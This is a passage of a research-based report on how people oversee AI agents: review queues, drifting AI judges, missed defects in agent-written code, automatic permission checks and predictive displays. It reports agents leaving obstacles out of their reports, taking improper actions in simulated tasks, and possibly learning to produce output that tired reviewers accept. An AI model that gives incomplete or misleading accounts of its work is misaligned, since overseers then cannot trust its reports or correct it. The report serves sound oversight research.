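None of these experiments involved an AI agent, but people who supervise agents also have plenty of changes to detect. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory, its software and the work around it change. The paper classified 262 papers relevant to testing agents and found that only 14 dealt mainly with whether test results stay valid over time, compared with 105 on how agents behave. These counts show how little attention the problem gets, but the paper did not measure how common drift is.

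An agent's behaviour can change even when its model doesn't. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, stresses that reliability also depends on the software around the model, including its memory, permissions and how it retrieves information. For example, the complaints agents might start refusing old warranty claims because someone limited the order search to the past two years, even though the model's version number stayed the same.

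New kinds of input can cause mistakes even when the agents have not changed. If the firm starts selling gas heaters, the agents may treat a report of a gas smell as an ordinary return. They would have made the same mistake a year earlier, but nobody had sent them such a complaint.

### When the judge changes too

Complaints are often too long or too numerous for staff to check, so the firm might have a second AI model grade the agents' replies. The grading model can change as well. In this invented example, the developer updates both models between January and June.

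| | Replies from January | Replies from June |
|---|---|---|
| January's judge | 90% acceptable | 84% acceptable |
| June's judge | 96% acceptable | 90% acceptable |

The agents' replies in June are worse by January's standard, but the overseer's screen shows 90% in both months because the judge has become more lenient.

The firm can check the judge as it would an overseer whose standards may have slipped, by having June's judge regrade January's replies. It also needs its own staff's verdicts on those replies, because a judge that gives higher marks may have stopped making mistakes rather than become too lenient.

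The percentage of items on which an AI judge agrees with staff is a weak test of the judge. In an example Jarmak uses, two graders agree on 90 of 100 items. They both pass 85 and both fail five, and each fails five that the other passes. If one grader is the firm's staff and the other is the AI judge, the judge has passed half of the ten replies that staff rejected. Two graders who each passed 90% of items at random would agree 82% of the time, so the judge has gained only 8 of the 18 percentage points possible above chance. Statisticians call this share kappa, and here it is 0.44.

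The stored replies should therefore include plenty of bad ones. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, and missing one would lower the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects in the test set, each miss would lower it by only 2.5 points. The firm then has to weight the results to estimate how the judge does on ordinary work, where defects are rarer.

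### Version notices, fixed cases and re-checks

A firm can ask to be notified whenever a model or tool changes, run the same test cases every week, and have staff re-check live cases after each known change. The table shows how much each measure helps with the changes described above.

| What changed | Version notice | Fixed test cases | Re-check of live cases after a known change |
|---|---|---|---|
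| The model | Gives the date, if the developer announces it | Reveal changed answers to familiar complaints | Measures the effect on current customers |
| The agents' memory | Usually none | Reveal it only if the test agents use the live memory | Nothing prompts it |
| A tool | Depends on whoever runs the tool | Reveal it if the tests use the live tool | Measures the effect, if someone reports the change |
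| The complaints | None | Miss new kinds of complaint | Nothing prompts it |

The overseer learns from an update notice when to be suspicious. If one in four past updates changed the agents' work, the chance of a change on the day of an update is 25% instead of 5%. In the earlier example, a bad day should then raise the overseer's estimate from 10% to 59%, rather than to 34%. But the notice can't show whether this particular update did any harm.

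Fixed cases help answer that question and can also reveal unannounced changes. Since the complaints are the same every week, a lasting difference in the results must come from the agents, their tools or the judge. The firm should add new cases when it launches a product, and report them separately so that results on the original cases can still be compared over time.

Only live cases show how the agents treat current customers. Staff should also sample some every week, even if no one has reported a change, because changes in memory and in the complaints don't prompt a re-check.

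Frequent updates can make this plan fail. Checking 50 cases a week, staff need about five weeks to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. If the firm gets a new model every month, it will never finish judging one in time. It could check about 250 cases in the first week after each update, or keep the old version running on a share of complaints until it has enough results to compare the two.

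## When the system moves faster than its overseer

Staff who test models can fall behind when a new one arrives every month. On an ordinary day, an overseer can fall behind the agents' decisions within an hour. This can happen because a situation gets worse while the overseer is still thinking about it, as a fire does, or because several agents need the overseer at once.

### Fifteen fires in eleven minutes

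In Brehmer's fire-fighting experiments, people learned to send a lot of help quickly. This is harder in the microworld WINFIRE, because crews have to be divided among several fires burning at once.

Güss, Tuason and Orduña (2015), in *Strategies, tactics, and errors in dynamic decision making in an Asian sample*, had 103 students in the Philippines command 12 fire trucks and helicopters. The first two minutes were quiet, and then 15 fires broke out over the rest of the 11-minute game. Each student played exactly the same game twice while two experimenters sat behind them and recorded their decisions.

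If a student had done nothing, 45% of the forest would have survived. On average, the students saved 50% in the first game and 63% in the second. In the second game, those who sent more helicopters and trucks within ten seconds of a fire starting saved more forest (r = 0.58 and 0.55). Those who more often dealt with one fire while neglecting others saved less (r = −0.47). The total number of orders had little correlation with the amount of forest saved (r = 0.11).

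A statistical analysis of the second game divided the students into two groups. The larger, faster group responded to several fires at once and saved 68% of the forest, while the slower group tended to focus on a single fire and saved 55%. Of the 89 students with complete results, 25 were in the slow group in both games and 31 moved out of it after the first.

These correlations probably exaggerate the harm of focusing on one fire, because a student who is losing has more fires burning and so more chances to neglect one. The second game also repeated the first, so some students may have remembered where the fires would start, whereas an overseer's next emergency is unlikely to repeat the last one.

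### Investigating while things get worse

A problem can grow while the overseer is finding out what is wrong. *Decision making in a dynamic task environment* (Kerstholt, 1992) describes an experiment built around this difficulty. People monitored an athlete's constantly changing fitness and had to step in whenever a decline had a physiological cause. They could investigate each decline first, at the risk of acting too late, or treat it immediately, which would often be unnecessary.

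Gonzalez (2005), in *Task Workload and Cognitive Abilities in Dynamic Decision Making*, cites Kerstholt's finding that people processed information faster as the system sped up. But processing information faster doesn't tell people when to stop collecting it and act. Kerstholt (1994), in *Het effect van training op de selectie van een beslisstrategie*, found that training without instructions on how to approach the task did not lead people to the best strategy. Training did help under high time pressure, which made only the barely trained people worse at combining information. The groups in Dörner and Güss's desert simulation who spent half their time collecting information similarly struggled to decide when to act.

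A rough calculation can help an overseer decide whether to pause a system first. Suppose the complaints agents may have started refusing valid warranty claims, and finding out will take two hours. If a wrongful refusal costs the firm $50 and a two-hour delay costs it $2 per customer, the overseer should pause warranty claims before investigating whenever the chance of a real fault is above 4% (2 / 50). A pause also can't overshoot the way a cut in the refund limit can, though some customers will have waited two hours for no reason if nothing was wrong.

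### Slow practice for a fast task

People who will have to work fast may learn more by practising slowly. Gonzalez had 51 students run a simulated water purification plant for three days. They opened and closed pumps, with at most five running at once, to move water out of a series of tanks before various deadlines.

For the first two days, one group played 24-minute games. A second group faced the same events in eight minutes, and a third played the slow version while also watching gauges and responding to radio messages. Everyone practised for 48 minutes a day, so the slow group played four games in total and the fast group played 12. On the third day, everyone played six fast games.

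Only the group that had practised slowly, without extra tasks, did significantly better on the third day than in practice. The benefit was largest for students with lower scores on a reasoning test. Across all three groups, students pumped out 84% of the water on time during practice and 88% on the third day. A program that chose pumps at random pumped out 83%, so the students had learned little that improved their scores during practice.

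Gonzalez compared the third day with the average of the first two, which could hide anything the fast group learned early. This concern is partly answered by an earlier experiment, *Learning Under High Cognitive Workload*, in which Lerch, Gonzalez and Lebiere (1999) gave 33 people a similar task. The slow and fast groups performed about equally on the first day. The slow group then improved faster, despite playing a third as many practice games. The people who improved most also came to rely less on standard scheduling rules. Lerch and colleagues think these participants were remembering what had worked in particular situations.

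The complaints firm could let a new overseer practise on recorded cases at a third of the normal speed. It is unknown whether this would help with AI agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of an interface for supervising several coding agents at once, describes a related question as open: whether training based on how people manage other people improves this kind of supervision.

### When review takes more time than there is

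Suppose four of the complaints agents each produce a decision every five minutes, and the overseer needs 90 seconds to review each one. The agents make 48 decisions an hour, 1.2 times the 40 that the overseer can review. After eight hours without a break, 64 decisions are waiting, and the last will wait 96 minutes.

Waiting becomes a problem well before the load reaches 1. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who review AI output:

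average wait = load / (1 − load) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time

Here c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. If every review takes exactly 90 seconds, c is 0. If the standard deviation equals the average, c is 1. The table shows the average wait before a review begins, assuming decisions arrive at random times.

| Decisions per hour | Load | Average wait if c = 0 | Average wait if c = 1 |
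|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 45 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 32 | 0.80 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 36 | 0.90 | 7 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 38 | 0.95 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 39 | 0.975 | 29 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 48 | 1.20 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Going from 36 decisions an hour to 38 doubles the long-run average wait. A queue that starts empty each morning may not reach the longest average waits by evening, but a firm that plans to keep its overseer busy 95% of the time leaves almost no time to catch up after a bad hour.

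Reviewing faster can make delays longer. Suppose the overseer has 36 decisions an hour and cuts each review from 90 seconds to 60. That alone would lower the load from 0.9 to 0.6. But if the shorter reviews let through mistakes in 5% of cases, and each mistake later takes the overseer 12 minutes to correct, the average case takes 96 seconds and the load rises to 0.96. Because a few cases now take very long, the formula gives an average wait of about 70 minutes, up from seven.

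Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a perfectly rational reviewer would check less as the queue grows, because time spent on one case delays all the others. Their result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing reviewers, but it suggests that a firm can't prevent hasty checks just by hiring conscientious people.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent customers' share orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

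A technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new software. That server still held old code that no longer tracked how much of an order it had filled, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million.

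Staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, did not display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong.

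The staff then tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system.

The account where the shares were piling up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. No person could have reacted in time, but a program enforcing the limit could have.

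Knight's program followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, so the case is evidence about speed, not about opaque or adaptive systems. The complaints agents act far more slowly than a trading program, but they can write to hundreds of customers while an overseer is still working out why one letter was wrong.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Many people who use AI agents have already stopped approving each step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most individual requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with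 permission checks switched off.

Anthropic found that experienced users approve less but interrupt more, according to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises AI research. In its figures, from February 2026, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Experienced users may be watching for trouble instead of checking every step. They may also interrupt more because, with approvals off, they can no longer object by refusing a request.

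The agents' longest sessions also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although the typical turn still took about 45 seconds. In a blog post, Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agents open at once. If each finished a turn every 45 seconds, the colleague would have to attend to one every six or seven seconds.

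### Ways to keep up, and what they cost

The complaints firm could slow its four agents to a combined 32 decisions an hour, which would bring the load down to 0.8 but give up a third of their output. If 48 complaints still arrive every hour, 16 of them will join a different queue. The firm could instead cap the overseer's hours, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that such a cap protects the reviewer without limiting the backlog. If the agents' work grows by 50% a year and review time stays the same, the share that people review has to fall by a third every year.

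*One option is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo.* If 12 of the 48 decisions an hour are large payments, and the overseer spends three minutes on each, reviews take 36 minutes of every hour, a load of 0.6. The overseer has twice as long for each important decision, but no longer sees the other 36. If one in ten of those is wrong, that makes about 29 mistakes in an eight-hour day. These may be easy to reverse, but only after someone notices them.

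*Automatic limits* work instantly and without fatigue, and a spending limit prevented some of the worst orders in the beer game. But a limit only catches problems in what it measures. A cap on daily refunds would miss wrongful refusals, because those save money. It would also stop payments during a product recall, when customers most need them. Limits on what an agent can access also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running agents in a closed-off environment as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

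Software can also judge each action instead of applying a fixed limit. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used an automatic check by default. It blocks actions that look risky and asks the user to take over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's test, the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and people did worse the more requests they had already seen. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

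*Grouping similar decisions* might let the overseer review 20 warranty refusals in ten minutes instead of 30, because the rules and the product are the same. At 48 decisions an hour, collecting 20 warranty refusals takes 25 minutes even if every decision is one, so the first customer waits at least that long. The overseer can also miss one bad decision in a group of good ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of single requests, which suggests that people engage more with one larger decision. But they may reject a plan because they want something different, so the higher rate is weak evidence that they would spot a dangerous step in it.

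### Refusals that come too late

An overseer's refusal is useful only if it arrives while the firm can still act on it. *SARC* (2026) proposes comparing the expected wait for review with how long the action can be undone without added cost. Suppose the bank lets the firm cancel a refund for 30 minutes. At a load of 0.95, with widely varying review times, the average wait is just under 30 minutes, but if review times follow an exponential distribution, about 35% of refunds wait longer than that. At a load of 0.8, fewer than 2% do. A firm whose reviews are too slow can add reviewers, send them fewer cases, forbid the action, or have the system refuse whenever nobody answers in time.

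Other actions may depend on the one under review. Suppose an agent approves a replacement kettle, and other agents then reserve one at the depot, book a courier and write to the customer. If the overseer rejects the replacement 40 minutes later, the firm can cancel the courier and return the kettle to stock, but the customer has already read the letter. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that controls what can happen next, and this overseer's review is of the first kind.

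Making every agent wait for the overseer's review would solve this, but it would slow the process to the overseer's speed. Adomaitis recounts a two-week experiment in which several agents built a large piece of software. When the system had to validate every intermediate result perfectly before continuing, it got stuck in loops. It made progress once the agents could carry on with imperfect code and fix it later. This is one anecdote, and faulty code is easier to fix than a letter a customer has already read.

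The complaints firm could let the agents continue up to the first step that is hard to reverse. The agents could reserve the kettle and draft the letter immediately, but they would not send the courier or the letter until the overseer approved. If the overseer said no, the firm would only have to cancel the reservation and delete the draft. However, the depot would sometimes hold kettles for customers who never receive them, and the firm would need to know in advance which steps it can reverse.

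## What people overseeing AI agents check and miss

Requiring an overseer to approve a letter before it is sent helps only if the overseer can tell when the letter is wrong. A few researchers have now directly studied people who supervise AI agents. Most of the people they studied write software, where agents are common and mistakes are fairly easy to verify.

### Code that passed its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. These users checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had already been right several times. Some skipped checks on purpose, while others realised only later that they had skipped them. One pointed out that even a long exchange with an AI can consist of little more than "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever didn't work.

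The researchers then gave 36 people aged 19 to 35 six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and people could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand in the code only after it passed automatic checks. The researchers had warned them that these checks covered only basic functions.

In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, meaning the code broke a requirement but still passed the checks. In the remaining two, a defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem.

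People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily identified the visible defects, which were hard to miss.

The detection rate ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the 39% isn't a general rate for agents' mistakes. Defects are also rarer in real work than in this experiment, which probably makes them easier to miss. But one participant admitted to trying less hard because nothing important was at stake.

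### Why the extra checks failed

People did more than the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases. The table shows where they went wrong on the 43 defects they didn't fix.

| What the person did | Defects not fixed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not one that would expose the defect | 5 |
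| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it successfully | 4 |

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a $30 charge with a $30 refund would reveal the defect, because the program would return $30 instead of zero. Testing a cancelled charge would not, because the code handled cancellations correctly. Nine of 12 people fixed this defect. Only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes, a defect that would show up in a test where one class started at the exact minute another ended.

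Some people asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests. This can help, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may repeat the mistake in its tests. The complaints overseer would run the same risk by asking the agents whether they had followed the refund policy. It would be better to test a rule the agents could have got wrong, for example with a complaint from someone who received a kettle as a gift.

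Better programmers found more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference. This tentatively suggests that the complaints firm should choose an overseer who knows how to settle complaints over one who mainly knows how to use agents.

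People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Fixing a defect takes time too, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking works. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. They may have felt more thorough because they had found it.

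### Whether failures make people more careful

Overall, seeing a visible failure did not help people find silent defects. They fixed 39% of those that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. But timing seemed to matter. When the silent defect was in the very next task, people fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only one of 11. (These add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so one of the published figures is slightly off.)

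Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short time, and that a single success may undo this. But if people had only returned to their usual level of care, they should have fixed about 39% of the later defects, and they fixed 9%. Those 11 results came from only six people, so chance may explain much of the drop. People may also have trusted the automatic checks more after seeing them catch something.

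Telling people how their earlier work had turned out seems more promising. After the researchers showed everyone the results of the first three tasks, the share of silent defects that people fixed rose from 28% to 51%. People were no more likely to make extra checks, but they interpreted the evidence better. In the first round, they recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 cases where their checks exposed it, compared with 19 of 20 in the second.

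Everyone saw their results, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The complaints firm could still try this cheaply by telling the overseer each week which approved decisions turned out wrong.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents professionally and found similar shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Some also judged an agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it.

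The developers rarely watched agents work. They split large jobs into small tasks and reviewed the results. Some read every line of code that would join a larger system but let agents run freely on prototypes. An agent might change other parts of the code while fixing a mistake, so developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents now often complete much longer tasks, so people who look only quickly at the result may miss more than they would have then.

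### Right results from the wrong method

People who check an agent's results can also miss a faulty method. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests whether agents can do ordinary research tasks. They discuss three ways to supervise an agent: auditing its work afterwards, watching it in real time and steering it beforehand.

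In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly, then averaged those figures across the group. Its answer was within the accepted range, but the team audited its steps and found that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to be close to average. Similarly, the complaints agents could refund about the right share of customers by judging how angry each one sounds instead of whether their appliance is faulty.

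An audit can catch this, but only after the agent has acted, and the records can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

Watching an agent in real time is harder because the overseer has to understand the records while the agent is still adding to them. Passi and Singh recommend showing the overseer a few signs that would reveal an important mistake. For example, the lab's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines don't alternate, there has been a mistake.

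Even a good sign won't reveal every error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that mixes them up can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look right. The complaints agents could misalign two tables by one row and send each customer the refund owed to the next, and the daily total on the overseer's screen would barely change.

The lab team checked its agents' work after each run instead of watching them continuously, so the leg plot shows what a useful sign of a problem might look like, but not whether people would notice it in time to stop the agent.

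The team debated how much of the scientific method to include in the instructions used to steer the agent. Short instructions leave the agent to guess, while detailed ones take effort to write and require the person to anticipate what could go wrong. One scientist also worried that detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent's ability. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

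This fieldwork shows how people can miss mistakes even when their job is to look for them, but not how often they do or which of the three kinds of supervision catches the most mistakes.

### What an agent leaves out of its report

An overseer who reads an agent's report instead of inspecting its work needs the report to be complete. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), in two tests the two new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. But they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so an agent's behaviour can improve while its reports become less complete. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

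Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises OpenAI's safety findings and refers to "known obstacles", so the problem lay in how they were reported. Suppose a complaints agent can't open a customer's order record. It guesses the purchase date from the customer's letter, refuses the claim and reports only that the warranty had expired. The overseer would find nothing wrong with that explanation. The firm could have its software log every failed lookup and show the failures beside the agent's report.

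### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents makes people worse at it. They think overseers face so many requests and so much text that they start approving without paying attention. Because the agents do the work, overseers also lose practice and become less able to recognise mistakes. If developers use these careless approvals to train new models, the models may learn to produce whatever tired people will accept.

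The evidence is strongest for the first part of this argument, where Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of automation research and on developers' accounts of tiring and losing touch with their code. Some of the evidence for skill loss comes from people who used AI to write essays, which differs from supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training only as a possibility.

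They give no measurements of the same overseers' skill before and after months of supervising agents. In the programming experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding defects, though 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The sources that support the argument also share an author, Passi, who co-wrote this paper, the interviews with developers and the laboratory study.

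Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, regularly do some of the work without AI, and rotate between tasks. Firms could plant known errors in the agents' work, stop rewarding people for approving large volumes, and check whether overseers ask for more information when more is at stake. Some of these ideas come from research in other settings, but they did not test them on people supervising agents.

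Settling some complaints by hand seems worthwhile even if the overseer's skills don't decline, because the overseer will have to do so whenever the agents are paused. Measuring how long the overseer's reviews take is harder to justify. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of surveillance, and an overseer who knows about it can wait before clicking "approve".

### What EU law expects

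Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware that people tend to trust it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system.

These duties will apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The complaints firm probably won't have to comply, because the Act does not list handling ordinary customer complaints as a high-risk use.

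The programming experiment suggests that giving people the means to oversee an agent isn't enough. Participants knew the checks were limited and could see and change all the code, yet they left 61% of the silent defects in place.

### How these errors compare with those in microworlds

Some of the programmers' errors resemble those in microworlds. Many programmers ran easy checks that revealed little, much as Dörner and Güss's participants took notes and made calculations because they knew how. Others had evidence of a defect but misread it, like the team that stopped spraying tsetse flies because the number of flies had barely changed. Acting without checking at all was common in microworlds but rare in the programming experiment.

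People overseeing AI agents also make errors that the mayor of a simulated town can't. They ask an agent to check itself, believe its incomplete report, or approve a good result that it reached in the wrong way. These errors are new because a simulated town doesn't choose its own methods or report on its own work.

The studies of coding agents did not test the microworld errors that involve delay and accumulation. The programming tasks were separate and took only minutes each, and people learned the results during the same session. They had no chance to over-correct in response to old figures, misjudge a growing backlog, or get used to work that was slowly getting worse. The interviews covered longer periods, but interviewees could not report a decline they had not noticed. The experiments on falling reliability and on blame among AI advisers come closer, but they too lasted hours at most.

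A firm with many overseers could test whether supervising agents erodes skill. For a year, it could have a random half of them settle some complaints by hand every week, while the others only supervised. It would plant the same errors in both groups' work and compare how many each group caught. If only those who just supervised got worse, lack of practice would be the likely cause. If both got worse, fatigue or growing trust in the agents would be a more likely explanation.

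## Predictive displays and what-if simulation

A predictive display shows where a system is heading as well as where it is, so the overseer doesn't have to work this out alone from old figures. A what-if simulation lets the overseer try an action on a model before taking it in the real system. Both could help with the errors people make when effects arrive late or build up slowly.

### How a predictive display works

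A predictive display runs a model of the system forward from its present state, much faster than real time, and draws the resulting path. Each run uses a stated assumption about what people will do. When new measurements arrive, the display runs the model again from them.

Suppose 200 complaints are waiting for human review. The agents send about 30 more a day, and the reviewers clear 25. The overseer has just arranged for two more reviewers, who will start on day 6 and raise the number cleared to 35 a day. The table shows the projected backlog with and without them.

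| Days ahead | Backlog without new reviewers | Backlog with new reviewers | Error from daily variation | Error if the average is wrong by three cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 225 | 225 | ±27 | ±15 |
| 10 | 250 | 200 | ±38 | ±30 |
| 20 | 300 | 150 | ±54 | ±60 |

The fourth column assumes that the number of cases sent each day varies independently, with a standard deviation of six. Busy and quiet days partly cancel out, so the resulting error in the predicted backlog grows with the square root of time. After n days, a range of ±2 × 6 × √n around the prediction should contain the real backlog about 95% of the time. A wrong average adds the same error every day, so its effect grows in direct proportion to time.

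After five days, the backlog is 225 whether or not the overseer has asked for help. An overseer who saw only the current count would watch it rise for a week after a good decision, and might ask for two more reviewers. The projection shows that the backlog will start to fall on day 6.

The gap between the two paths is also more dependable than either path alone. If the agents send more cases than expected, both paths rise by the same amount and stay 150 cases apart on day 20. The overseer can therefore choose between the two options with some confidence, but cannot promise a customer a date.

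### From submarines to chemical plants

Warner (1969), in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, traces predictive displays to Ziebolz and Paynter, who described the idea in 1953, and to Kelley, who developed it from 1960 and tested it on a submarine control task. NASA considered such displays for driving unmanned lunar vehicles but sent astronauts instead. Verplank (1978), in *Display aids for remote control of untethered undersea vehicles*, proposed one for operators who see only slow, delayed pictures, and reported good control in simulations where control was otherwise practically impossible. *Predictive Displays for Survey Vessels* describes a version for inexperienced helmsmen, who often oversteer because a ship responds to its rudder after a lag. The display predicts where the ship will be a short time later, and the helmsman steers to keep that predicted position on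 the planned path. Aircraft cockpits now show pilots the predicted paths of other planes.

Warner compared three displays in a task where people had to bring a simulated object to a target as quickly as possible. The object kept moving after they stopped pushing it, so they had to judge when to reverse the push. One display showed no prediction, another showed what would happen if the current push continued, and a third let people try a push on a model before deciding whether to apply it. People timed their actions about equally well with the two predictive displays. Without a prediction, their results varied more and generally got worse the further ahead they had to think.

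Trying an action on the model first matters more when experimenting on the real system uses up resources. Warner cites a study by McCoy and Frost in which people had to bring one spacecraft to another using as little fuel as possible. Those whose display could show the result of a different action used 16% to 30% less fuel than those who could only see where their present action was leading. The second group had to fire the real engines to find out what a different action would do. The complaints overseer faces a similar problem, because testing a new refund limit on real customers loses money and goodwill.

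### Faster diagnosis without better diagnosis

People can learn from a prediction that trouble is coming without learning why. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested an early-warning display with 61 chemical engineering students who monitored a simulated distillation unit. In each task, a fault such as a failing pump set off a sequence of alarms, and the students picked the cause from a list as soon as they felt ready. Every student did two scored tasks with ordinary alarms and two with a display that also predicted the next alarms, on average 28 seconds before they sounded.

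Students took an average of 124 seconds to reach a diagnosis with the warnings and 144 seconds without them (p = 0.033), but their diagnoses were no more accurate. The right cause scored 1, and a wrong cause in the right part of the unit scored 0.5. Students averaged 0.648 with the warnings and 0.701 without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.174). Adhitya and colleagues suggest that students with the warnings received the same information sooner but reasoned about it in the same way.

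The third of students with the lowest total scores averaged 0.29 with the warnings and 0.46 without them, while the best third averaged about 0.94 either way. The warnings may have rushed the weaker students into guessing. However, the researchers grouped the students by the same scores they then compared, so a new experiment would have to confirm the drop. The students also couldn't act on their diagnoses, so nobody knows whether 20 seconds would have prevented any damage.

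At the complaints desk, a projection might show that wrongful refusals will pass 5% of cases on Thursday. The overseer learns more from this than from an arrow marking a figure that has already changed, and has a few extra days to respond. The projection doesn't show whether the sorting agent or a new instruction is causing the rise.

Ecological interfaces are a possible remedy because they show the rules a process must obey. A well-known test case is the microworld DURESS, in which people control the flow and heating of water through two reservoirs. *what does an ecological interface look like* (2018) explains that DURESS's designer, Vicente, organised the display around the balance of mass and energy. If ten litres a minute flow into a reservoir, six flow out and the volume rises by only three, then a litre a minute is leaking or a sensor is wrong. An operator can see this even if nobody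 anticipated that particular fault.

The complaints firm could build a similar display for its review cases, since every case the agents send must be either cleared or waiting. Suppose the agents sent 150 cases last week, the reviewers cleared 125 and the backlog grew by only ten. Fifteen cases would be unaccounted for, and the overseer would know where to start looking. But this kind of conservation check works only for things the firm can count, so it would not reveal that the agents had refused a refund unfairly.

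Better insight can also make people intervene too often. *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* summarises an air traffic control experiment by Borst and three colleagues. Participants monitored an automated system that detected aircraft conflicts and proposed solutions, and they stepped in when its advice looked wrong. Links in the ecological display also led them to take control when there was no fault. An overseer who understands a case well may similarly replace an agent's acceptable decision with one they prefer, which takes time and may not help the customer.

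### Trying decisions on a model first

What-if tools have a mixed record. Nadj, Maedche and Schieder (2020), in *The effect of interactive analytical dashboard features on situation awareness*, had 83 graduate students plan four weeks of production at an imaginary bicycle company with a limited supply of parts. Each student made one plan with a dashboard for searching and filtering the data, and another with a dashboard that also showed immediately which parts would run short under the plan so far. They averaged 2.18 errors with this what-if feature and 2.82 without it.

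The students also knew less about their plans when they used the what-if feature. The researchers blanked the screen four times during each task and asked questions, such as how many of a certain part the orders required. Students answered fewer correctly with the feature, and eye-tracking showed that they studied the display less.

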